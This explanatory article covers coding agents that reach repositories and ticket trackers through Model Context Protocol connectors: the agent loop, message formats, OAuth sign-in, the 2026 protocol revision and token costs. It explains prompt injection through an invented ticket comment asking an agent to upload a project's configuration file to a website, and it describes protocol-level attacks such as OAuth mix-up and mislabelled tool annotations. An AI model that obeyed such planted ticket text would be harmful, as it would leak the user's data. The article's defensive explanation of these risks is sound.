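# Coding agents that work on repositories and tickets through standard tool connectors

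## What a connected coding agent is

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, run commands, edit code and act on the results. Earlier programming assistants produced snippets that a developer had to check and correct by hand. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents as completing programming tasks on their own by running shell commands, working on files and executing tests. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. The application that runs the agent is called the host, and it may be an editor, a terminal program or a cloud service.

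Much of the information a developer needs to change code is stored outside it, such as bug reports in a tracker, discussions in review threads and test results on a build server. A connector is a program that lets an agent use the functions of such a system as tools. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a host application find and call tools offered by separate programs. With the right connectors, an agent can read a ticket, find the faulty code, change it and propose the fix to the project's maintainers. It acts through a person's account, with the access that person has granted.

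### Repositories, tickets and pull requests

According to the glossary of GitHub, a code-hosting service, a repository contains all of a project's files and each file's revision history. A ticket is a recorded bug, request or task. GitHub calls its tickets issues, and anyone can open one on a public repository, so an agent that reads tickets may be reading text from strangers. That text can contain instructions meant for the agent, which is called prompt injection.

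A branch is a parallel version of the repository, where a developer can work without disturbing the main version. A commit is a saved change to one or more files, stored with a unique identifier, its author and the time. A pull request is a proposal to merge the commits on one branch into another, usually the main one. It has its own discussion thread, and the project's collaborators accept or reject it. Continuous integration (CI) automatically runs builds, tests and other tasks in response to events in the repository, typically a new commit. Each of these tasks is called a CI job.

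Someone with read access to a repository can copy the code, and someone with write access can also push changes. Administrators can protect a branch so that nobody can merge into it until the required CI tests pass and a reviewer approves. These controls predate coding agents, and they apply to an agent's changes as they do to a person's, provided the agent has to go through a pull request.

### The agent loop

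A language model by itself only produces text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's Codex turns that text into work on a codebase:

1. The host assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. At the start this includes standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request.
2. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, a structured request to run one named function with given arguments.
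3. If it is a tool call, the host runs the function and appends the output to the context.
4. The host sends the enlarged context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

The model can affect files and other outside systems only through step 3, so the host is the natural place to block a call or ask a person before running it.

Anthropic gives a short worked example for Claude Code, in which a developer asks for a fix to the failing tests of a file named auth.ts. On the first pass the model requests a run of the test suite, and the output shows three failures. On the second it reads the source file and the test file. On the third it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth pass yields only text, a one-line report that the bug is gone. A simple question may need two or three passes and a larger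 restructuring dozens of tool calls. The developer can cap the number of passes or the money spent; a cap of two would have stopped this run before the edit. (Anthropic calls each pass a turn. OpenAI uses the same word for the whole exchange from the user's request to the final message, so a limit "per turn" can mean quite different things in the two products.)

Codex does not store the conversation on the model's side, so it resends the whole history on every pass. Suppose each pass adds 2,000 tokens, the units in which a model reads text and vendors bill for it. After 20 passes the conversation is 40,000 tokens long, but the host has sent 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens in total. This total grows with the square of the number of passes. OpenAI avoids most of the repeated computation by caching its work on the part of the context that has not changed. Bolin writes that with this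 caching, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly. The caching fails if anything near the beginning of the context changes, including the tool list. Codex's first support for MCP had a bug that listed the connectors' tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses.

The context also has a maximum size. When a session nears that limit, the host replaces the older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. It recommends putting lasting rules in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the host loads as guidance for the agent. Claude Code sends that file's contents with every request.

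Connectors enter this loop through the tool list. In Codex, the list contains tools for running shell commands, updating a plan and searching the web, plus any tools from the user's connectors, each with a name, a description and a set of parameters. Connector tools are listed for the model in the same way as built-in ones, but Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox, which limits the files and networks a running program can reach, covers only the built-in shell tool. Connector tools have to enforce their own limits, so locking down the shell doesn't restrict what the agent can do to the ticket tracker.

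### How connectors came to share a standard

Language models could call outside functions before MCP existed. OpenAI introduced function calling in 2023, and GitHub built the first tool use in Copilot on top of it. But each provider had its own format, plugins and extensions, so developers had to write a separate integration for every pair of assistant and system. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* gives the example of five assistants and ten internal systems, which require fifty integrations, each with its own sign-in method and failure modes. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each system needs only one implementation, for a total of fifteen. In general, n assistants and m systems need n + m implementations instead of n × m integrations.

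The sum somewhat overstates the saving, because hosts do not all support the same parts of the protocol. When GitHub released a hosted connector in June 2025, Copilot could use it in the VS Code editor but not yet in JetBrains, Xcode or Eclipse, which supported only connectors installed on the user's own machine.

MCP began at Anthropic, where teams building prototypes kept developing similar ways to request data and call tools. Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created the protocol, and the company released it as open source on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a general way to connect AI assistants to the systems where data is stored. Development tools were prominent from the start. The first ready-made connectors covered GitHub, the version-control program Git, Google Drive, Slack, the database Postgres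 and the browser-automation tool Puppeteer. The coding-tool companies Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph were already working with the protocol.

MCP is more useful as a standard because Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google also support it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support on 26 March 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) reported that support came first to the company's toolkit for building agents, with the ChatGPT desktop app and the API to follow. Google came next, and Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling MCP "a good protocol". In December 2025, Google extended its support from its models to its own services (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025, *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for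 Google services*).

Meanwhile, the owners of code hosts and trackers began to run connectors themselves. Most early connectors ran on the user's machine, which made them awkward for companies to install and manage. That changed when contributors added support for OAuth, a sign-in standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. GitHub's hosted connector gives any compatible host application access to issues, pull requests and code files, with nothing to install. Atlassian, which makes the tracker Jira and the documentation system Confluence, also opened a beta of its hosted connector in 2025, with Anthropic as its first partner. Claude users could use it to summarize Jira tickets or create them, individually or in bulk, within their existing permissions.

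On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the Linux kernel. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund. According to its announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), it started with two other projects: Block's agent framework goose and OpenAI's instruction-file format AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers keep control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). In July 2026, the maintainers finalized a major revision of the specification.

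Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports that MCP had more than 10,000 active public connectors by the time of the donation, and that its Python and TypeScript development kits were downloaded over 97 million times a month. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated builds download the same package repeatedly. Support for the protocol in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and VS Code is better evidence that it has become the common standard.

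### Three ways of working

Every coding agent runs the same loop, but people use it in three arrangements, which differ in who starts a run and when someone looks at the work.

In the first, a developer directs the agent in an editor or terminal. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a session as a conversation in which the developer states a task, the agent gathers information, makes changes and checks them, and the developer can interrupt or type a correction while it works. The agent can reach the project's files and, in principle, run any command the developer could. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends this arrangement for exploring and deciding, when the next request depends on the last result.

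A developer can direct an agent without approving each step. Claude Code has a manual mode that requires approval before file edits and shell commands, but recent versions start terminal and VS Code sessions in an automatic mode. In this mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky, so even a developer at the keyboard may see a change only after the agent has made it.

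The second arrangement starts from a ticket. On GitHub, a developer can pick Copilot from the list of assignees, as they would a colleague. Copilot then works in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers, where it can explore the code, make changes and run tests, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. A session lasts at most 59 minutes and can change only one repository. GitHub's own connector, which is on by default, lets the agent read issues and past pull requests in that repository. Developers can also hand over work from Jira, Linear or Azure Boards.

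When someone assigns an issue to Copilot, the agent receives the issue's title, description and existing comments. GitHub notes that it does not see comments added to the issue later, so follow-ups belong on the pull request that every assignment produces. A person can follow the logs while the agent works, but the main check comes at the end, when Copilot requests a review. The quality of the issue therefore matters much more than in a live session, where the developer can supply a missing detail as soon as they notice the gap.

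The third is the unattended run, which starts on an event or a schedule and proceeds without anyone approving steps as they happen. Someone writes the instructions once, and the agent carries them out each time the trigger fires. GitHub added this to Copilot on 2 June 2026. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) lists hourly, daily and weekly schedules, new issues, and new or updated pull requests as triggers. Typical jobs are labeling incoming issues, trying to fix failing tests each night and drafting release notes. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, the feature is available only in private and internal repositories, and by default it ignores events from people without write access. A separate GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, was in public preview in 2026. It runs agents from several vendors as CI jobs, following plain-language instructions,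 and the agents have read-only access unless the workflow's owner declares otherwise.

Whether a run is supervised or unattended does not depend on where the agent runs. Claude Code has a command that repeats a request at a set interval on the developer's own computer, for instance to check a pull request every five minutes and repair failing CI jobs. If the developer steps away, the run becomes unattended but keeps the access the developer set up for a supervised one.

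In an invented example, a user of a small open-source library files ticket 412, reporting that CSV export drops the last row when the file has no final newline. CSV is a plain-text format for tables with one row per line, and a final newline is the line break after the last row, which some programs omit. A maintainer could fix the bug with an agent in the terminal or assign the ticket to a cloud agent, or an unattended run could start as soon as the user files the ticket.

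## How a connector carries a request

Suppose a maintainer of the CSV library opens an agent in the terminal and asks it to read ticket 412. The model returns a tool call, and the host has to deliver it to the tracker's connector. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the messages for this exchange. Each revision of the specification is identified by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28.

### Host, client and connector

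A host can use several connectors (MCP calls them servers) at once. For each one, it creates a separate client, the component inside the host that exchanges messages with that connector. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this separation maintains security boundaries between connectors. The tracker's connector, for example, does not receive the messages that the host sends to a database connector. However, the model reads the results from every connector in one context and can copy text from one connector's results into a call to another.

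A client and a connector can exchange messages in two standard ways. The client starts a local connector as a subprocess on the user's machine, writes messages to its standard input, one per line, and reads replies from its standard output. This is MCP's stdio transport, and Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) recommends that the client restart the connector if it exits unexpectedly. A hosted connector runs on a remote machine, and the client sends it each message as an HTTP POST request to a single web address. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires HTTP connectors to check the Origin header, which identifies the website a browser request came from. Without that check, a hostile web page could reach a connector through the user's browser.

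The messages mean the same thing on both transports, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of transports. The main practical difference is how the user signs in. A hosted connector normally uses OAuth, while a local one takes its access credential from its environment, for example from a variable the user has set.

### Finding the right tool

Before the model can call a tool, the host needs a list of the available tools. The client may start with a `server/discover` request. The reply lists the protocol versions and features that the connector supports, and can include plain-language guidance for the model on using it. Every connector must support this request, but Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) makes it optional for clients. A client can instead send the request it needs straight away and handle an error if the versions do not match.

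The client then sends a `tools/list` request, and the connector returns a definition of each tool. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a description of the tool's purpose and an input schema. It can also contain an output schema that describes the tool's results. Each connector defines its own tools. A hypothetical tool for reading ticket 412 might be named `get_ticket` and described as returning a ticket's title, body and comments. The input schema specifies which arguments a tool accepts, using JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. For `get_ticket`, it might require one integer argument, `number`.

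The host adds the tool definitions to the context, which uses tokens. The model chooses a tool based mostly on these definitions, so a vague description can cause it to choose the wrong one.

Tool names need to be unique only within one connector. If the code host and the ticket tracker both offer a tool named `search`, the host application has to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix. The specification advises against using the connector's self-reported name as the prefix, because two connectors may have the same name. The tool list can also depend on the access credential. For example, a connector can leave out the tools for changing tickets if the credential is read-only.

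### The call and its result

To read the ticket, the model returns a call to `get_ticket` with the number 412. The client sends it to the connector in this form:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_ticket",
    "arguments": { "number": 412 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
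        "elicitation": {}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

- `jsonrpc` gives the version of JSON-RPC, the general format for requests and replies on which MCP builds.
- `id` is a number or string that the client chooses. The reply has the same `id`, so the client can match replies to requests when several are in progress.
- `method` is the operation, in this case a tool call.
- `params` holds the details of the operation. Within it, `name` is the tool and `arguments` contains the values that the model supplied.
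- `_meta` holds information about the request itself. `protocolVersion` is the revision that the client is using, and `clientCapabilities` lists the optional features it supports. `elicitation` means that the client can put a connector's questions to the user.

The connector must reject a request that lacks either of the two fields in `_meta`, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of the base protocol. The client should also add its name and version, but MCP does not verify them, so a connector should not base security decisions on them.

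The connector checks the arguments, fetches the ticket from the tracker and returns a result with the `id` 7. Its `resultType` field has the value `complete`, and its `content` field holds the text of the ticket. The host adds that text to the context, and the agent loop continues as it would after any other tool call.

If ticket 412 does not exist, the connector returns a result marked as an error, with an explanation. The host should pass this to the model, which may be able to correct the call and try again. An unknown tool name or a malformed message instead produces a protocol error. Hosts may also show protocol errors to the model, but the model is less likely to be able to fix them.

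### Why the 2026 revision removed sessions

Under the previous revision, 2025-11-25, the client had to send an `initialize` request before that call to exchange protocol versions and capabilities with the connector. A hosted connector then returned a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request.

This worked well for one program talking to another on a developer's machine, but it caused trouble for larger services, as Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28*. These services run many copies of a connector behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among them. A session existed only on the copy that had opened it, so operators had to route each client back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared store of sessions. If the connection dropped, the client had to set up a new session.

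Under the new revision, each request contains everything needed to process it, so any copy of the connector can answer it. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes this as one of the changes developers requested most.

The revision also makes HTTP traffic easier to manage. The client now copies the method and the tool name into two HTTP headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. A company's gateway, which filters or forwards traffic, can use them to limit or block calls to a particular tool without reading the message body. The connector must reject a request if the headers and the body disagree. According to Model Context Protocol, different parts of a network might otherwise act on different information. For example, a caller could put a harmless tool name in the header for the gateway to approve and a different one in the body for the connector to run.

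Tool lists now come with an expiry time and a setting for whether users can share a stored copy, so clients don't need to fetch them repeatedly. Connectors should also return their tools in the same order each time, which helps prevent cache misses like those Codex had.

Some tools still need to keep state between calls. A connector for testing web pages, for instance, has to keep a browser open. It can now return an identifier for the browser, called a handle, which the model includes as an argument in later calls. In its post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) argues that this often works better than a hidden session, because the model can see the handle and use it across several tools. But the model has to copy the handle correctly, and the handle may be lost when the host summarizes a long conversation.

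Attackers who obtained a session identifier could impersonate its user, and the security company Akamai lists this session hijacking among the risks that the revision reduces or eliminates. Handles can create a similar risk. A connector with sign-in should check on every call that the user is allowed to access whatever the handle refers to. If the connector has no sign-in, anyone who obtains the handle can use it, so Model Context Protocol recommends that handles from these connectors be hard to guess and expire after a limited time.

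With sessions removed, a client can no longer resume an interrupted reply from a hosted connector and must send the whole request again with a new `id`, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Resending is harmless when the agent is reading ticket 412, but a repeated call to add a comment could add it twice unless the connector checks for duplicates.

A client that supports only the new revision cannot use a connector that supports only older ones, or vice versa. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) allows clients and connectors to support both. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that the company's directory listed over 950 connectors and that support for the revision was still rolling out across Claude products. Old and new versions will probably coexist for some time.

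### When a tool needs an answer midway

Reading a ticket needs no confirmation, but closing a batch of them might. Suppose the maintainer asks the agent to close three duplicates of ticket 412, and the connector requires confirmation for changes to several tickets. In earlier revisions, the connector would have sent its own request to the client over a connection that both sides kept open. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaces this with two independent calls:

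1. The client calls the tool with the three ticket numbers.
2. The connector returns a result of type `input_required`. It contains a question for the user, such as "Close 3 tickets?", and it may contain state data that only the connector can interpret.
3. The host shows the question to the user.
4. The client repeats the original call with a new `id`, the user's answer and an unchanged copy of the state data.
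5. The connector closes the tickets and returns an ordinary result.

The connector does not have to store anything between the two calls, because the second call contains everything it needs. But the state data passes through the client, where someone could alter it, perhaps to change which tickets the tool will close. If altered data could do more than make the request fail, the connector must protect the data with a cryptographic check and reject any altered copy. It should also tie the data to the user and the original call, and set a short time limit. Someone could still use the same confirmation twice within that limit, so a tool that must act only once needs its own safeguard.

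Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, named two uses in the release announcement: confirming the cost of a new project before creating it, and confirming a query that would delete data.

The connector's developers decide when a request requires an answer from the user, and the host's own approval prompts are separate. A connector can now ask the user a question only while it is processing a request, so the user no longer receives prompts unrelated to anything the agent did. An affirmative answer does not prove that a person approved the action, because the specification lets the client gather answers "from the user or other sources".

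### Jobs that take minutes

A project's full test suite may take longer to run than the client or the network will keep a request open. For such jobs, MCP's optional Tasks extension lets a connector return a task identifier immediately and continue the work in the background.

As Jaiswal describes it, the first reply also gives the task's status and suggests how often to check it. The client sends `tasks/get` requests until the status changes from working to completed, failed or cancelled. If the job needs approval partway through, the status becomes `input_required`, and the client sends the answer in a `tasks/update` request. The client can request cancellation, but the connector may be unable to stop the job. The identifier remains valid if the connection drops, so the client can reconnect and resume checking without restarting the tests.

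The client declares that it supports the extension, and the connector determines which calls to run as tasks. The November 2025 revision had an experimental version of this feature, including a request for listing existing tasks. The maintainers removed that request because, without sessions, they found no safe way to limit the list to the caller's own tasks.

### Signing in with OAuth

Authorization is optional in MCP, and a connector that only serves public documentation may not need it. For hosted connectors that do, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies a procedure based on OAuth. It relies on an authorization server, a service that signs the user in and issues access credentials. The connector's owner may run this service, or it may belong to another organization. If the maintainer has never used the tracker's connector before, the procedure works as follows:

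1. The client sends a request without an access credential. The connector refuses it with HTTP status 401 and provides the address of a document about itself. It should also list the permissions that the client needs, which OAuth calls scopes.
2. The client fetches the document, which identifies the authorization server.
3. The client fetches a second document from the authorization server. This gives the addresses for signing in and obtaining credentials, along with the authorization server's own identifier, called the issuer. The client records the issuer.
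4. The client opens the sign-in page in the user's browser. The link identifies the client, the connector and the scopes. It also includes a value that the client has computed from a random secret, without revealing the secret.
5. The user signs in and approves the access. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code, and it should include its issuer.
6. The client compares this issuer with the one it recorded and stops if they differ.
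7. The client sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, which returns an access credential. The secret shows that the program using the code is the one that started the sign-in.
8. The client includes the credential in every request to the connector, which must check that the authorization server issued it for that connector.

Step 8 prevents a credential for one connector from working at another. If the agent later tries to close a ticket with a read-only credential, the connector should reply with the scope the call requires. The client can then ask the user to approve the additional access.

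The new revision requires step 6 to prevent a mix-up attack, which is possible when a client uses several authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them (Duende Software, 2026). The attacker redirects the user to an honest authorization server, but the client still has the attacker's server on record. After the user signs in, the client sends the honest server's code to the attacker. According to Model Context Protocol, the attack is more common in MCP, where one client connects to many servers.

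The client detects the switch by comparing issuers. The issuers must match exactly, so the client rejects the reply if one has even an extra slash at the end. But the specification only recommends that authorization servers include their issuer in replies. If a reply has no issuer and the server has not announced that it includes one, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect a future revision to make the issuer mandatory.

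The authorization server also needs to identify the program requesting access. Developers can register a program with it in advance, but that is impractical when any host may connect to any connector. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends a Client ID Metadata Document when the host and authorization server have no existing relationship. The host's developer publishes this JSON file on the web, and its URL becomes the program's client ID. The file must contain that ID, the program's name and the URLs to which the authorization server may return the user.

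When the client starts the sign-in, the authorization server fetches the file. It checks that the identifier matches the file's address and that the file lists the return address, then shows the client's name on the approval page. The same file works with every authorization server that supports the method. The file ties the client's identifier to a web address, but it doesn't show whether the client is trustworthy.

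### Deprecated features and the next revision

The 2026 revision marks several features as deprecated. They still work, but new hosts and connectors should not adopt them. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists their replacements and the earliest dates for removal:

| Feature | Purpose | Replacement | Earliest removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | Gives the connector a list of directories to work in | Tool arguments, resource addresses or the connector's configuration | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 |
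| Sampling | Lets the connector request text from the host's model | Direct calls from the connector to a model provider | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 |
| Logging | Sends the connector's log messages to the client | Standard error output, or the monitoring standard OpenTelemetry | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 |
| Dynamic Client Registration | Lets a client register itself with each authorization server | Client ID Metadata Documents | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 |
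| HTTP+SSE transport | Connects clients to hosted connectors in an older way | The current HTTP transport | Three months after the deprecation policy becomes final |

The list also includes two Sampling settings that the maintainers had already deprecated in November 2025. Jaiswal explains that Sampling complicated security because connectors could send requests back to the host's model. The release announcement gives developers a year to switch from the old HTTP transport, which is longer than the minimum in the list.

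The next revision should arrive on 30 March 2027, too early to remove the first four features in the table. In November 2026, the maintainers announced in Model Context Protocol's *Posts* (2026) that they will release new revisions on the last Tuesday of every March and September. Proposals that are not ready will wait for a later release. The maintainers are also drafting an extension for file transfers, which they expect to finalize before the end of 2026. It would let a client upload a large file directly to storage without the model reading it.

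### What the protocol does not settle

OAuth helps the client send the right credential to the right connector, and JSON Schema lets both sides check the structure of the data. Neither shows whether the model should trust the text inside a ticket. Suppose a stranger comments on ticket 412 that reproducing the bug requires uploading the project's configuration file to a certain website. The comment is valid text, and the connector correctly returns it as part of the ticket.

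The result format in Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard field for marking text, such as a ticket comment, as untrusted. Connectors can annotate content with its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed, but not with how trustworthy its author is. A connector could include the commenter's name and role, and a host could apply its own rules to them, but MCP doesn't require either.

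Tools can have annotations that describe their behavior. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted connector. The connector supplies its own annotations, so it could label a tool that deletes tickets as read-only. A host that skips approval for tools labeled read-only is therefore relying on the connector's developer to label them correctly.

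The specification's guidance on user consent consists of recommendations, which implementers can depart from for good reason. A person should always be able to refuse a tool call. Applications should show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and ask the user to confirm operations. They should also show the arguments before sending a call, so the user can notice if it would leak data. But the specification also allows any form of user interaction that suits the application. A host can use MCP for unattended runs, in which nobody sees these prompts.

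Connectors must validate tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. The specification does not define sanitizing in detail. A connector can remove hidden characters or unsafe markup, but malicious instructions in plain English are much harder to filter out because legitimate tickets also contain instructions.

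## Choosing between a connector, the command line and built-in access

A connector is only one way to get ticket 412 into the agent's context. If the CSV library is on GitHub, the agent can also use GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, by running `gh issue view 412 --json title,body,comments` in a shell, which prints the ticket as JSON. Or the host can add the ticket to the context, as GitHub does when someone assigns an issue to its cloud agent. The agent can likewise read files through GitHub's connector, with a shell command such as `cat`, or with the host's own file-reading tool.

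| | MCP connector | Shell command | Built into the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Add a web address and sign in, or install a local program | Install the program and sign in, unless the developer already uses it | None for local files; for tickets, the vendor chooses which trackers to support |
| Authentication | OAuth if hosted, a stored access credential if local | Usually the developer's own login | The user's account on the machine, or the host's link to the tracker |
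| Results | Text, sometimes with a declared structure | Text, or JSON if the program offers it; the agent can filter both before reading | A format that the host's developers chose for the model |
| Token cost | Tool definitions and results | Results, plus any help text and retries | Results; the definitions are part of the host's standard prompt |
| Logging | The host, the connector and any gateway can record each call | The host records the command, but one script can send many requests | The host records each call |
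| Restriction | By tool and by credential | By command pattern, sandbox and credential | By tool and, in some hosts, by file path |

A hosted connector needs little more than a sign-in, while the local version of GitHub's connector requires users to download a packaged program and create an access credential. A developer who already uses `gh` has nothing to set up, but the agent can then do anything the developer's `gh` login allows. Nordic APIs' *MCP vs. CLI* describes a command-line program as a stand-in for the user, and suggests MCP for agents that serve several users or deal mainly with other machines.

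Shell commands are also harder to restrict precisely. A host might allow `gh issue view` and block `gh issue close`, but `gh api` can send almost any request to GitHub, and a single line can chain several commands. A connector can provide a separate tool for closing tickets, which the host can leave out.

### Why most agents support MCP and Pi does not

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agent systems, mostly in their July 2026 releases, but uses a March snapshot of Claude Code. Eight support MCP: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenHands, Hermes, OpenCode and OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a general assistant that passes coding work to other agents; without it, the count is seven of ten. Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent do not support MCP. Pi, a deliberately small coding agent, omits MCP by design, and its documentation recommends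 building command-line tools with README files instead.

Pi supports skills, as do eight of the other systems. A skill is a folder with an instruction file and sometimes scripts. Most of these agents load only its name and description at first and read the rest when a task needs it. A skill can therefore explain a command-line program without adding much text to every request. The study counted what developers chose to build and did not test which design works better.

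Pi's creator, Mario Zechner, objects mainly to what connectors put in the model's context. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025), Zechner argues that models write better code when the developer controls exactly what they receive. Pi's standard prompt lists only four tools, which read, edit and write files and run shell commands. In *What if you don't need MCP at all?* (2025), Zechner adds that popular connectors have many tools and long descriptions because they try to cover every use. Developers who want to extend someone else's connector must also learn its code first. In *MCP vs CLI* (2025), Zechner points out that GitHub's connector repeats functions that `gh` already has, but in a small benchmark Zechner found that connectors and command-line tools can both be efficient if the developer takes care.

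The main arguments for MCP are that one connector works in any compatible host, including chat applications without a shell, and that a company can permit and audit each tool separately. Armin Ronacher (2025) likes command-line tools, but writes in *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools* that they have problems that are hard to resolve. The two approaches can also be combined. Ronacher describes mcporter, a program that makes a connector's tools available as shell commands, so an agent without MCP support can still use services that offer only a connector.

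### What tool definitions cost

The host resends the tool definitions with every model call, so over a whole run they add up to:

tools × tokens per definition × model calls

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that GitHub's connector has 35 tools, whose definitions take up about 26,000 tokens. If an agent needs 20 model calls to fix a ticket (an invented figure), the host sends about 520,000 tokens of definitions in total (26,000 × 20).

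The prices that Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) list in *MCP vs. CLI* for Claude Opus 4.8 give the cost in dollars:

- Without caching, all 520,000 tokens cost $5 per million, for a total of $2.60.
- With caching, the first call stores the 26,000 tokens at $6.25 per million, which costs $0.16. The other 19 calls read them back at $0.50 per million, which costs $0.25. The total is $0.41.

Caching thus removes 84% of the cost in this example, provided that the tool list stays the same and the cache does not expire. However, the tool definitions still fill 13% of a 200,000-token context before the agent has read the ticket.

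PolicyLayer, which sells a product for limiting connectors' tools, got a different count for GitHub's connector, measuring 86 tools and 14,406 tokens, or about 168 tokens per tool. With that count, the same 20 calls would cost $1.44 without caching and $0.23 with it. Connectors change between versions and models divide text into tokens differently, so a team that cares about the cost should measure its own set-up.

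Each added connector uses more tokens. Anthropic's example of five connectors, including GitHub and Slack, has 58 tools and uses about 55,000 tokens. Adding Jira would use another 17,000. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* also warns that Claude becomes significantly worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

### How GitHub shrank its tool list

GitHub released its local connector in April 2025, and outside contributors quickly added tools for more GitHub features. Morrow (2026), who leads the connector's development, recalls in *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* that the number of tools peaked above 100. Within about a month, agents were using GitHub less effectively and running out of context sooner. Morrow first let users choose groups of tools and let agents switch groups on when needed. This helped little, because most people kept the default settings.

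GitHub therefore looked at which tools people used and reduced the default set to five groups, covering repositories, issues, pull requests, users and basic context. According to Morrow, this cut the initial load by about 49%. GitHub also merged related tools. It replaced six tools for reading different parts of a pull request with one, `pull_request_read`, which has an argument that selects the part. GitHub (2026) reported that merging the tools for GitHub Projects, its planning boards, saved around 23,000 tokens. By the time of Morrow's talk, the default list had about 40 tools. Users who want fewer can enable tools one by one.

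Merging several operations into one tool makes narrow permissions harder to enforce. The connector's `label_write` tool can create, update or delete a label, so a host that allows only creation has to check the argument as well as the tool's name.

The connector also hides tools that certain credentials cannot use, and it returns less data. Morrow's team dropped fields from the output of a tool that lists pull requests, which removed more than 75% of its tokens. Some tools now perform several steps in one call. If an operation takes five requests to GitHub, the connector can make all five, so the model does not have to read each intermediate result.

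### Loading tools on demand

A host can also keep most tool definitions out of the context until the agent needs them. In Anthropic's version, the model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few frequently used tools. To open a pull request, it searches for "github", and the host adds the full definitions of the matching tools. The model then calls one of them as usual. The beginning of the context does not change, so caching still works.

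Anthropic estimates that the search tool takes about 500 tokens and the three to five tools a typical task needs take about 3,000. If the host sent these definitions with every call in the 20-call example, they would total about 70,000 tokens instead of 520,000. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, searching also raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

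The method has spread since Claude Code introduced it. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex defers connector tools by default and ranks them by how well their text matches the search. Hermes switches to searching when the definitions of connector and plugin tools would take up more than 10% of the context. Anthropic has made searching the default in its toolkit for building agents. But searching adds a step, and a tool with a vague description may never turn up. Anthropic expects less benefit when there are fewer than ten tools or when the agent uses the tools in every session.

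### Does the command line produce better results?

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave 729 tasks to three types of agent. One could use only a connector's tools. Another operated the website through a browser. The third had a terminal and wrote its own requests to the platform's API, the interface that a service offers to other programs. The tasks covered the code host GitLab, the IT-service platform ServiceNow and the business software ERPNext. The ranges below cover four models:

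| Agent | Success on GitLab | Success on all tasks | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | 45–49% | 33–39% | $0.11–$0.58 |
| Browser | 81–85% | 69–80% | $0.43–$3.97 |
| Terminal | 71–80% | 73–79% | $0.09–$1.22 |

The connector agents failed mostly because they lacked suitable tools. One ServiceNow task was to order an iPad Pro. The connector agent found the item but had no tool to order it, so it created a support ticket instead. The terminal agent sent malformed data and tried some wrong addresses, then corrected both and completed the order.

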